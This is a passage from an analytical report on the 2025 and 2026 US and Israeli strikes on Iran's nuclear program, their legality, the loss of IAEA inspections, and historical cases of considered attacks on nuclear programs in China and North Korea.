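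Israel could not destroy Fordow without American help. Brett McGurk, a former White House official, warned on CNN that a war that left Fordow intact could make matters worse, because Iran would have more reason to build a bomb and still have the means. Netanyahu had nevertheless said that the strikes would "eliminate" Iran's nuclear program. Davenport infers that he meant to draw the United States into the war, which is plausible because Israel did urge Washington to join.

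On the first day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Israel's action "unilateral" and said the United States was not involved. For a week, President Trump wavered in public between more negotiations and an attack.

On 22 June American stealth bombers that had flown for 18 hours from Missouri dropped Massive Ordnance Penetrators on Fordow and Natanz. The United States had never before used this "bunker buster", its largest conventional bomb, in an attack. It drives deep into the ground before a delayed fuse sets it off. The tunnels at Isfahan were reportedly too deep for these bombs, so submarines fired cruise missiles at targets on the surface. Grossi told the Security Council that the entrances to the storage tunnels also appeared to have been hit, and that Iran had reported no increase in radiation outside the three sites (IAEA). Estimates of the delay to Iran's program soon ranged from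 a few months to many years, and Vance admitted that the United States did not know whether it had destroyed the uranium enriched to 60%.

Iran launched more than 100 drones within hours of the first Israeli attack, and then fired ballistic missiles throughout the war. Israel intercepted most of them with American help, but some hit apartment buildings, and one hit a hospital. Sa'ar wrote in his letter that 24 Israeli civilians had died by 17 June. Far more people died in Iran. Galbraith cites one estimate of over 1,000, including more than 400 civilians. By comparison, Israel's raid on Osiraq killed 11 people.

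Iran retaliated more cautiously against the United States. On 23 June it fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, after warning of the attack in advance, which limited the damage. Trump treated this as a token response and announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran the same evening. The ceasefire took effect after some confusion about its timing. Syria had not retaliated in 2007, when Israel's silence about its strike gave Assad a way to avoid retaliating. Israel and the United States announced their attacks on Iran immediately, so Iran's leaders did not have that option.

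### The letters to the Security Council

Article 51 of the UN Charter calls on states to report acts of self-defense to the Security Council immediately, but Israel's letter is dated four days after its first strike, and the US letter is dated five days after the bombing of Fordow.

Sa'ar called the attack a "measure of last resort" and "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". He described the threat as "existential and imminent", and the missile exchanges of 2024 as part of an ongoing armed conflict. In his speech on 13 June, Netanyahu had said that the hardest choice for any leader is "to thwart a danger before it is fully materialized". That is close to a definition of a preventive strike, whereas Sa'ar used the language of pre-emption in his letter.

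In its letter reporting the strikes, the United States said it had acted in "collective self-defence" of Israel and to protect its own interests. Its legal case therefore depends partly on whether Israel's attack was lawful, which lawyers dispute. The United States also claimed that "peaceful measures were exhausted", although Israel had attacked two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Washington had "betrayed diplomacy mid-negotiation". American officials answered that Iran had refused to bargain in good faith, but the attack made it impossible to find out whether Iran's promised counterproposal would have changed anything.

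Iran wrote to the Council sooner, calling the Israeli attack a "brazen and unlawful act of aggression" in a letter of 13 June (Iravani, 2025). Three days later it invoked Article 51 for its own strikes on Israel, and it could base that claim on an armed attack that was still under way. In his letter, Sa'ar also claims self-defense but never cites Article 51.

In Washington, critics argued that Trump needed approval from Congress, which has the constitutional power to declare war. Trump told Congress on 23 June that his authority as commander in chief was enough for strikes "limited in scope and purpose". The Senate then declined, by 53 votes to 47, to advance a bill against further hostilities.

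### A milder response than in 1981

In 1981 the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 487, which condemned the Osiraq raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. Iran cited the resolution as a precedent when it asked the United Nations to condemn the attacks of 2025 (The New Region, 2025, *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites*). The Council did not pass a resolution condemning those attacks, and the United States could have vetoed one.

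Many governments objected. At the emergency meeting Iran requested on 22 June, the representatives of Russia, China, Algeria, Iraq, Pakistan and Sierra Leone doubted or denied that the American bombing was legal. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the bombing a "perilous turn". Only Israel clearly supported it, though some other members spoke against an Iranian nuclear weapon.

By contrast, the leaders of the G7, which includes close US allies such as Britain, France and Germany, affirmed on 16 June that "Israel has a right to defend itself" and called Iran "the principal source of regional instability and terror" (G7, 2025). They asked for protection of civilians and a wider de-escalation, but did not criticize Israel for starting the war, whereas in 1981 Washington had helped condemn Israel while making sure that it escaped punishment.

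France's position was less consistent than the G7 joint statement suggests. A week after signing it, President Emmanuel Macron said he shared the aim of keeping Iran from getting a bomb but that "there is no legality" in the American strikes. He questioned those strikes more openly than the G7 had questioned Israel's, even though the United States described its attack as a defense of Israel.

Oman had mediated the talks that the war interrupted. Qatar condemned Iran's missile attack on Al Udeid as a "blatant violation" of its sovereignty, its airspace and the UN Charter. Iran had warned of the attack and nobody died in it, yet Qatar's language was about as strong as the Security Council's had been over Osiraq.

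The American veto explains why the Council did not act, but Iran's own conduct probably better explains why the G7 was so sympathetic to Israel. In 1981, Resolution 487 noted that the IAEA was satisfied with safeguards in Iraq, whereas the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance the day before the war. Iran had also fired missiles at Israel twice in the previous year and armed groups that were fighting Israel. Even so, the three sites the United States bombed were declared and under safeguards, as Osiraq had been, and inspectors had visited Fordow less than two weeks before the US strike.

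Grossi objected to the attacks from the start, saying on 13 June that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, "regardless of the context or circumstances". He also cited IAEA General Conference resolutions from 1985 and 1990, passed after Osiraq, which treat any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities as a violation of the UN Charter (IAEA). On 20 June he warned the Security Council that such attacks could spread radioactivity beyond the borders of the country attacked, and that military escalation was delaying a diplomatic solution (IAEA).

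Davenport describes Grossi's words as a condemnation. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, told Macron that Iran no longer trusted the IAEA mainly because it had never condemned the United States and Israel. Grossi had stated the general rule forcefully, but after the Osiraq strike the IAEA had gone further, condemning Israel by name and suspending technical assistance to it. On 2 July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

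## Iran's nuclear program after the June 2025 strikes

Within two weeks of the American bombing, US and Israeli agencies had given four estimates of the damage, ranging from a few months of delay to many years. None was based on inspections, because the IAEA had stopped work in Iran when the attacks began. Its inspectors have not seen Iran's highly enriched uranium since. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, partly over the same program.

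### The first damage estimates

The shortest estimate came from the US military's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). CNN reported on 24 June 2025 that a preliminary DIA assessment put the delay at a few months. Analysts wrote it about a day after the bombing and had low confidence in it. They thought that the bombs had sealed entrances without collapsing the underground halls, that many centrifuges might still work, and that Iran had moved uranium away before the strikes. They were estimating how soon Iran could resume work with what it had left.

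CIA director John Ratcliffe answered the next day that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, citing new intelligence from a source he called historically reliable. He later stressed to members of Congress that Iran had lost its uranium metal plant at Isfahan. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said on 2 July that the department estimated the strikes had set the program back one to two years, probably closer to two.

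Israel's Atomic Energy Commission gave the longest estimate. It estimated that the American bombing, together with Israel's attacks on other parts of the program, had delayed an Iranian nuclear weapon by "many years", and that the delay could last indefinitely if Iran did not get access to nuclear material.

The DIA and CIA estimates are easier to reconcile than the public argument suggested. Rebuilding an industry of 20,000 centrifuges could take years, but a state that already has uranium enriched to 60% needs only a small plant to enrich it to weapons grade. The officials who gave the longer estimates also had a reason to favor them, since President Donald Trump had already said the strikes had "obliterated" the program.

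Later evidence suggests that the DIA underestimated the damage to the plants. According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. An analysis in the same newspaper, *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites*, puts the number of centrifuges left there at or near zero. But much of the uranium on which Israel's estimate depended seems to have survived.

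### The end of inspections

By the end of June 2025 the IAEA had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume at all declared facilities. Iran also agreed to report on the bombed plants and the material in them. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, records that Iran had still not supplied this information.

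Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile begun restoring UN sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement, ended six earlier resolutions against Iran but included a "snapback" procedure. A party to the agreement could bring the old resolutions back by complaining to the Council, unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return. The three European governments offered to delay snapback if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. They decided Iran had not done enough, and the sanctions returned in late September.

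The restored resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water work. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that Iran, Russia and China call the procedure that restored them legally invalid. At a Security Council meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, China also said that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. On their view, Iran has no UN obligation to stop enriching, while the United States and the Europeans hold that it does.

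Grossi told the agency's board that inspectors had returned in autumn 2025 to many undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the board asked him to report on the location and quantity of Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran canceled the Cairo agreement the same day. In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that the declared material was still in peaceful use. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

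The IAEA stopped inspecting again when the second war began. Over the rest of 2026, it inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, in June and September. That plant runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, so inspectors learned nothing there about the bombed plants or the stock of uranium enriched to 60%.

### The unverified uranium and the missing plant

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the rest partly from the enrichment plants' past operating records. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that IAEA guidelines call for checking such material every month. By December 2026, the agency had not checked the stock for about a year and a half. News reports still often give 440.9 kg as Iran's current stock, although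 the IAEA says it cannot provide any information on the stock's current size or location.

Most of the missing uranium is probably in the tunnels at Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that 265 to 287 kg might be there and up to 80 kg at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz (ynet, *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*, 2026). Radio Farda (2026), a US-funded Persian-language broadcaster, reported that the IAEA believes more than 200 kg survived at Isfahan and Natanz. Nobody has confirmed either estimate on the ground.

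Iran may be able to retrieve at least part of this stock. It keeps most of the uranium as a gas compound in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so it could move hundreds of kilograms without large vehicles. US intelligence agencies reportedly think that Iranians can reach the Isfahan material through a narrow opening, though the United States and others watch the site continuously. But the Jerusalem Post's analyst says the uranium is deep under rubble and expects recovery to take weeks or months with special machinery.

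The IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance in satellite images from early 2026. In its report of 27 February, it confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% inside, according to a Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail (2026). The tunnels appear to have survived the June 2025 strikes, although missiles hit their entrances. Iran could have been removing uranium, strengthening the entrances against another attack, or doing something unrelated to the stock. In November 2026 the agency again cited traffic there when it asked for access.

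The enrichment plant that Iran announced just before Israel attacked in June 2025 may be in the Isfahan complex. No inspector has visited it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran said in February 2026 that the plant had been attacked by military forces. To check this, the IAEA offered to begin by examining the plant's design, either at the site or in Tehran, but Iran did not agree.

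The Institute for Science and International Security thinks Iran meant to build the plant in the tunnels that hold the uranium. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) presumes that the IAEA is worried about Iran moving uranium to the plant. The plant would not need many working centrifuges. On Goldston's figures, a single cascade of 175 IR-6 machines could bring all 440.9 kg to 90% in about seven and a half months. But there is no public evidence that Iran ever installed centrifuges there, and Grossi said in October 2025 that Iran did not appear to be enriching anywhere, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear chief tells AP Iran isn't actively enriching uranium* (2025).

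### The war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi advising on verification. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials, and hit Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defenses, airfields, and missile and drone launch sites. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases in the region, closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping, and hit data centers in the Gulf.

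Trump said that a major reason for the war was to deny Iran the ability to develop nuclear weapons. WGAU's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that he still insisted that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's program. These claims are hard to reconcile unless Iran was rebuilding, and the agency had seen no sign of repairs to the bombed facilities.

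The attackers hit several nuclear sites, though less heavily than in 2025. On 3 March the IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz, and Iran later reported further attacks there. The attacks severely damaged the heavy-water production plant at Khondab. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026), the attackers also struck a plant at Ardakan that makes uranium ore concentrate and a centrifuge workshop at Karaj that Israel had bombed in 2025. The institute also reports strikes on sites linked to weapons work, which the IAEA does not list.

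Iran reported four attacks on the grounds of the Bushehr power plant, where a reactor was operating. Satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 meters from the reactor. The attacks did not hit it, but they came close enough to carry some of the radiation risk that Begin had wanted to avoid at Osiraq.

Reuters nevertheless reported in November that neither country had launched "major strikes" on Iranian nuclear sites since 2025. This is consistent with the IAEA's list if "major" means an attempt to destroy an enrichment plant, because most of the damage the agency recorded in 2026 was to entrances and supporting facilities.

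A ceasefire took effect on 8 April, but the two sides continued to exchange attacks. In early June Iranian drones badly damaged a terminal at Kuwait's main airport and killed one person (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*, 2026). On 18 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on ending the war, which gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement on the nuclear program and the removal of sanctions. The Jerusalem Post's analyst thought the concession that made the deal possible was Iran's willingness to give up or dilute its uranium enriched to 60%. If Iran had done so, inspectors would have had to locate and measure the stock. But the 17 August deadline passed without an agreement (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026).

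Accounts differ on whether the war is over. The Arms Control Association writes that the June memorandum ended it, while Reuters wrote in November that the United States had been at war with Iran for nine months. Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal, and told Vice President JD Vance, who had helped negotiate the memorandum, to concentrate on crime and corruption at home. In early December Araghchi said Iran was still offering its plan to reopen the strait and cease hostilities, and that talks could resume if Washington was serious (Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026)). He also said Iran was better prepared for another war than it had been for the last one.

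### What a second war says about the first

The second war, in 2026, does not prove that the June 2025 strikes missed or did little damage. The attackers aimed mostly at targets other than the enrichment plants, which fits the evidence that the plants were already out of use. Their opening targets also show that they had motives beyond the nuclear program, so the war might have happened even if Iran's uranium had been under seal.

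The return to war shows that the governments behind the first strikes did not believe those strikes had removed the danger. Israel had called June 2025 the last window of opportunity to stop an Iranian bomb, yet eight months later it was fighting again. Trump went further on 4 November 2026, telling reporters that he would "do it again because long term, it's the only answer". If preventing a bomb requires repeated wars, the policy's toll is much higher than that of the twelve days of fighting in 2025.

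The first strikes also left the attackers knowing less about the program. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA could say almost to the kilogram how much uranium enriched to 60% Iran had. By February 2026 the United States and Israel had to rely on satellites and spies to judge whether Iran was recovering it. With less information, a government may struggle to rule out the worst case and may find another attack easier to justify.

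Supporters of the strikes can fairly reply that Iran was adding more than 30 kg of uranium enriched to 60% a month in June 2025 and is not known to have made any since. The program is much smaller than it was. But in the summer of 2026, after both wars, Ellie Geranmayeh, who follows Iran at the European Council on Foreign Relations, told The New York Times that "the capability is largely still there", as ynet reported.

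### No visible repairs and no inspections

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was reportedly 23 to three, with eight abstentions (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). The formal ground was Iran's failure to cooperate over uranium traces at undeclared sites, the same dispute that lay behind the board's finding of June 2025 (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). The sponsors also complained that Iran had given inspectors no access to any nuclear facility in the latest reporting period (UK government, 2026). Iran's foreign ministry blamed any non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks may explain the lack of access since June 2025, but not the undeclared uranium, which is much older.

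The Security Council met on 27 October at the request of the United States, Britain, France, Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia. Russia and China tried to prevent the meeting. Grossi told the Council that since June 2025 his agency had "not identified any activity to repair or reconstruct" any facility damaged in 2025 or 2026. Iran's deputy ambassador, Gholamhossein Darzi, condemned the Council's silence about the strikes and did not respond to the request for inspections.

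Grossi's statement is good evidence that Iran has not restarted the plants it had before the war, because rebuilding large centrifuge halls would take trucks, cranes and power equipment that satellites could probably see. The statement is weaker evidence about smaller work. In January the Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026) described a new roof on one building at Isfahan and a path cleared through the destroyed building next to it. In February inspectors reported regular activity they could not explain at bombed enrichment sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). Iran may have been salvaging equipment, which would not count as repair.

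Iran also has good reason not to rebuild at sites its enemies have bombed twice. The Jerusalem Post's analyst thinks Iran may have abandoned those sites because new ones make more sense. The Institute for Science and International Security names Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, as a possible place to make, assemble and run centrifuges. No one has shown that Iran is building in secret elsewhere, as Iraq did after 1981, but the lack of repairs at the bombed sites doesn't rule it out.

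Inspectors could settle some of this, but in November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed amid "persistent, explicit, and public threats" of attack by the American president. It also objected to a US offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program. In a statement to IAEA members, Iran argued that the United States, which sits on the agency's board, would learn what inspectors found and might use it to choose targets. The four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented access.

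Iran's fear of revealing where its uranium is stored is reasonable, since the United States and Israel have twice attacked it during negotiations, and the exact location would help anyone planning a third attack. But secrecy also gives Iran something to bargain with, and it would help Iran hide an undeclared plant if it had one. Iran let inspectors into Bushehr in June, soon after attacks on that site, so the danger of attack does not by itself prevent inspections. Iran has also said that it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit.

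Western governments now want access for inspectors before they will trust Iran, while Iran wants the threats to stop before it grants that access. The IAEA has suggested "technical and gradual measures" to bring inspectors back, which might begin with sites that contain no sensitive material. Starting there would restore some contact but leave Iran's uranium enriched to 60% unverified.

### Iran's interest in a weapon and the treaty

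Iranian politicians have talked more openly about leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty since the second war. In September 2026 lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). By November lawmakers were also debating a change in nuclear doctrine (Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026), and a senior member of parliament called withdrawal a "serious national demand" (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026). Press TV is Iranian state media, so its reports show what the authorities are willing to publicize, possibly as a warning to the West.

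Ebrahim Azizi, who heads the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said on 23 November that parliament would quickly pass a law to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty once the country's leadership decided to leave. *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* (2026), the Russian parliament's newspaper, reported his statement, citing Iran's Fars news agency. By early December the leadership had not announced a decision. Withdrawal would end Iran's obligation to accept safeguards under the treaty. Inspectors already have no access to the sensitive sites, so the immediate practical loss would be small, but other governments would probably see withdrawal as a step toward a bomb.

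Evidence of a decision to build a weapon would be harder to find, and none is public. The US judgment in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon relied partly on Ali Khamenei's restraint, and he has since died. His successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, came to power during a war with two nuclear-armed states, which gives him reason to want a deterrent but also to fear another attack if they caught him building one.

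## How governments decided whether the danger justified an attack

The four attacks alone can't show what makes a government decide to strike, because other governments faced similar dangers and held back. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann lists many such cases in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's main nuclear site at Dimona in 1967. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. The United States planned attacks on China's program in 1963–64 and on North Korea's Yongbyon site in 1994 but carried out neither. Declassified files and the planners' accounts help explain why.

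### China, 1963–64

Mao Zedong authorized a Chinese bomb program in January 1955, and by 1961 President John F. Kennedy was looking for ways to restrain it. An adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed the discussions of an attack as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". But Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) uses declassified documents to show that officials drew up plans and that Bundy led much of the effort.

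These officials knew little about their target. A memorandum in Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001) shows that in February 1961 the US Air Force thought China might test a bomb late that year. The CIA thought 1963 more likely. Analysts assumed China's first bomb would use plutonium, and in 1963 they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They also thought the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was far from ready, but it was months away from producing enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon.

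In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, sent the Pentagon a list of options that ranged from diplomatic pressure to a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, writing for the Chiefs, called overt force "unrealistic". He thought China might not keep a promise made under attack, and might retaliate if the United States acted alone. He also thought Soviet cooperation could be "the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence".

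Kennedy already hoped for that cooperation, because China and the Soviet Union had fallen out and Moscow had stopped helping the Chinese program. In July 1963 he sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban and to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's program or accept American action. Harriman got the treaty, but Khrushchev would not discuss measures against China and said that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained". He may have believed this, but he would also have found it hard to defend plotting with Washington against another communist state.

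The Americans then considered attacking without Soviet help. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed sending commandos to Chinese nuclear sites. Kennedy doubted that 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou without China shooting down their planes. He also wanted to avoid another failure like the Bay of Pigs, the CIA-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The CIA still agreed to study the idea with Taiwan. That fall, a Taiwanese pilot tried and failed to fly an infrared camera over Baotou to learn whether the supposed reactor was running, since the Americans would not have bombed it if it was. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing. It required a great many sorties, which is probably why the Chiefs also suggested studying a nuclear attack.

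Until late 1963 no civilian official had analyzed in detail whether the benefits of attacking China's nuclear program would outweigh the harms. In October of that year Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. Because American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach the United States, he expected China's leaders to stay cautious and to want the bomb mainly as a deterrent. In April 1964 he finished a study of a possible attack. He thought that destroying the program would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb. But he also thought that the United States might not know about every site, and that China would probably rebuild within four or five years, perhaps underground, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He concluded that the threat did not justify actions with "great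 political costs or high military risks".

Bundy thought the State Department was playing down the political effects of a Chinese bomb. But by then Kennedy was dead, and President Lyndon Johnson was more anxious to avoid war with China. Satellite photographs from August 1964 showed a test tower at Lop Nur, in western China. On 15 September Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would reconsider only if fighting broke out for another reason. They also proposed approaching Moscow one last time, and Johnson agreed to all of this the same day. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had "no importance" against either superpower. Johnson was also campaigning as a peace candidate that fall, although Burr and Richelson cannot tell how much the election influenced him.

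China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964. To the Americans' surprise, the debris showed that it had used uranium, so a raid on Baotou alone would have left the enrichment plant standing. Burr and Richelson judge that Robert Johnson's forecast of a cautious China proved far more accurate than Kennedy's fears. Officials could not be sure of that at the time. George Rathjens, of the US arms control agency, objected in December 1964 that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China.

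### North Korea, 1994

Thirty years later, the United States had much better evidence about North Korea. Inspectors had visited Yongbyon and handled the reactor fuel, according to Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary of defense, in Harvard Magazine's *The Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003). In the spring of 1994, North Korea shut down the reactor and began removing fuel rods that contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs. Sigal's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* adds that the IAEA could not get the access it needed to establish how much plutonium North Korea had already separated.

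North Korea's next step was to extract the plutonium from the rods, which gave the Americans a deadline. Carter and William Perry, the defense secretary in 1994, later explained in *The Crisis Last Time*, published in The New York Times, that the North could move separated plutonium anywhere, making it much harder to find and destroy.

Perry ordered a plan to destroy the site with conventional weapons. The planners were confident they could collapse the reactor and bury the plutonium without spreading radioactivity, even if the reactor was running. Begin, by contrast, had insisted that Israel could not bomb Osiraq once the reactor had started up. The point of no return therefore depends partly on the attacker's weapons and on the risks it will accept.

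North Korea's army, with a million men at the border and thousands of artillery pieces aimed at Seoul, was a greater obstacle to a strike than the reactor. Carter told Frontline in *Kim's Nuclear Gamble* (2003) that planners had expected "many, many tens of thousands of deaths" in a war. The Washington Examiner's *The time a US president considered bombing a nuclear facility — but blinked* gives a Pentagon estimate of up to one million casualties, which normally include the wounded.

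South Korea would have suffered many of these losses. In April 1994 its defense minister told Perry that another war would leave the country "totally wiped out", according to a cable published by the National Security Archive (2014), a research group in Washington. Another document from the archive (2013) shows that North Korean officers warned the Americans they would not wait, as Iraq had before the 1991 war, while the United States gathered troops. Sending reinforcements to protect South Korea might therefore have started the war they were meant to deter.

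The planners disagreed about whether to accept that risk. Perry decided against the strike because he expected North Korea to retaliate against South Korea and feared a much larger war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn't go to war* (2017). Carter said in 2003 that he had thought the risk worth running. Yet Fuhrmann quotes Perry as saying that the administration was "prepared to risk a war to stop it". Perry may have regarded force as a last resort that he never needed because North Korea offered a deal first.

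The offer came through former president Jimmy Carter, who was visiting North Korea in June 1994. According to PBS, he telephoned the White House while President Bill Clinton's top officials were meeting and reported that North Korea would let inspectors back in on certain conditions. He then announced the possible deal on CNN, which made it very hard for Clinton to order an attack. The Cato Institute also credits South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, but relies on Kim's own memoir.

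Under the resulting Agreed Framework, North Korea froze Yongbyon in return for energy aid. Inspectors verified the freeze for eight years. But the agreement did not provide for regular checks elsewhere in the country, and North Korea secretly began a uranium enrichment program. The deal collapsed in 2002.

### The four attacks compared

In 1964 and 1994 the United States saw a deadline approaching but did not attack. The governments that carried out the four attacks often had less certain evidence or a less urgent deadline.

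| Attack | Who judged the danger | Evidence they had | What an outside body had found | What set the deadline | Whether the target could retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osiraq, 1981 | Israel's cabinet, by ten votes to six | A reactor under construction; estimates of one to ten years to a bomb | The IAEA was satisfied with safeguards in Iraq | Expected fueling and startup; perhaps also Israel's election | To a limited extent, since Iraq was already at war with Iran |
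| Al-Kibar, 2007 | Israel's government, after President George W. Bush declined to strike | Photographs of a nearly finished reactor, but no known reprocessing plant | Nothing, because Syria had hidden the site from the IAEA | Expected startup around the end of 2007 | Yes; Israel feared war and kept silent to avoid it |
| Stuxnet, 2007–10 | Probably the US and Israeli governments | Enrichment at Natanz; US agencies judged in 2007 that weapons work had stopped in 2003 | IAEA inspectors visited Natanz regularly | No known deadline, though the attackers wanted time for talks | Yes, but the attackers disguised the damage as equipment failure |
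| Iran, June 2025 | Israel's government, then President Donald Trump | A large stock of 60% uranium; Israeli claims of weapons work that US agencies did not endorse | The IAEA found non-compliance, but no credible sign of an ongoing, structured secret program | Israel claimed a point of no return but named no dated event | Yes, with missiles and drones, though its defenses and allies were weaker than before |

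Before the attacks, the IAEA had not found an active weapons program in any of these cases. Inspectors do not look for everything that intelligence agencies do, so their failure to find one did not prove that the danger was small. But US intelligence agencies did not provide proof of an active program either. Bush declined to bomb Syria without such proof, whereas Trump bombed Iran anyway.

### Fuhrmann and Kreps's study of attacks, 1941–2000

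*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) was the first large statistical study of these decisions, and it compares more cases than these histories can. Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every instance they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons, and tested four explanations of when this happens.

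They found that governments were more likely to target a program when they believed its owner might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive in other ways. According to Fuhrmann's later survey, this fear came mainly from a history of violent conflict between the two states and a highly authoritarian government in the target. Every non-nuclear country whose program was attacked was undemocratic, although democracies such as Britain, France, India and Australia had also built or considered a bomb. Algeria was authoritarian and may have wanted nuclear weapons, but it had not fought a major war with Israel, and Israel did not attack its program.

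The result for past conflict is fairly strong. In the 2010 version, Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated its coefficient at 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. An estimate nearly three times its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance. Other researchers later got the same figure from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether the list of cases is complete. Historians first publicly documented the American plans against China in 1988, more than twenty years later, and governments may still be keeping similar plans secret.

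Fuhrmann and Kreps found no support for the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters such attacks. This is surprising because fear of retaliation helped stop the United States from attacking nuclear sites in China and North Korea. The study may not show this effect because it covers attacks that governments considered as well as those they carried out. Fuhrmann lists the plans for China and Yongbyon as cases of serious consideration, so both would support the finding that hostility leads governments to consider an attack, even though the United States then decided that the likely harm was too great.

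Fuhrmann's survey also includes evidence that the prospect of condemnation can discourage an attack. Indian officials gave it as one reason for not bombing Kahuta, and Bush wrote that an unannounced attack on Syria would cause "severe blowback". The statistical results are therefore a better guide to which programs governments consider attacking than to why they finally attack or hold back.

The data also mix attacks in peacetime with attacks during wars that had started for other reasons. The wartime attacks include the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in the 1940s, Iraq's bombing of Iran's Bushehr plant in the 1980s and American bombing during the 1991 Gulf War. An attack on a reactor is less likely to start a war if the two states are already fighting one. Of the four attacks in the table, only Osiraq falls within the period of the study.

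### Whether the attackers shared a threshold

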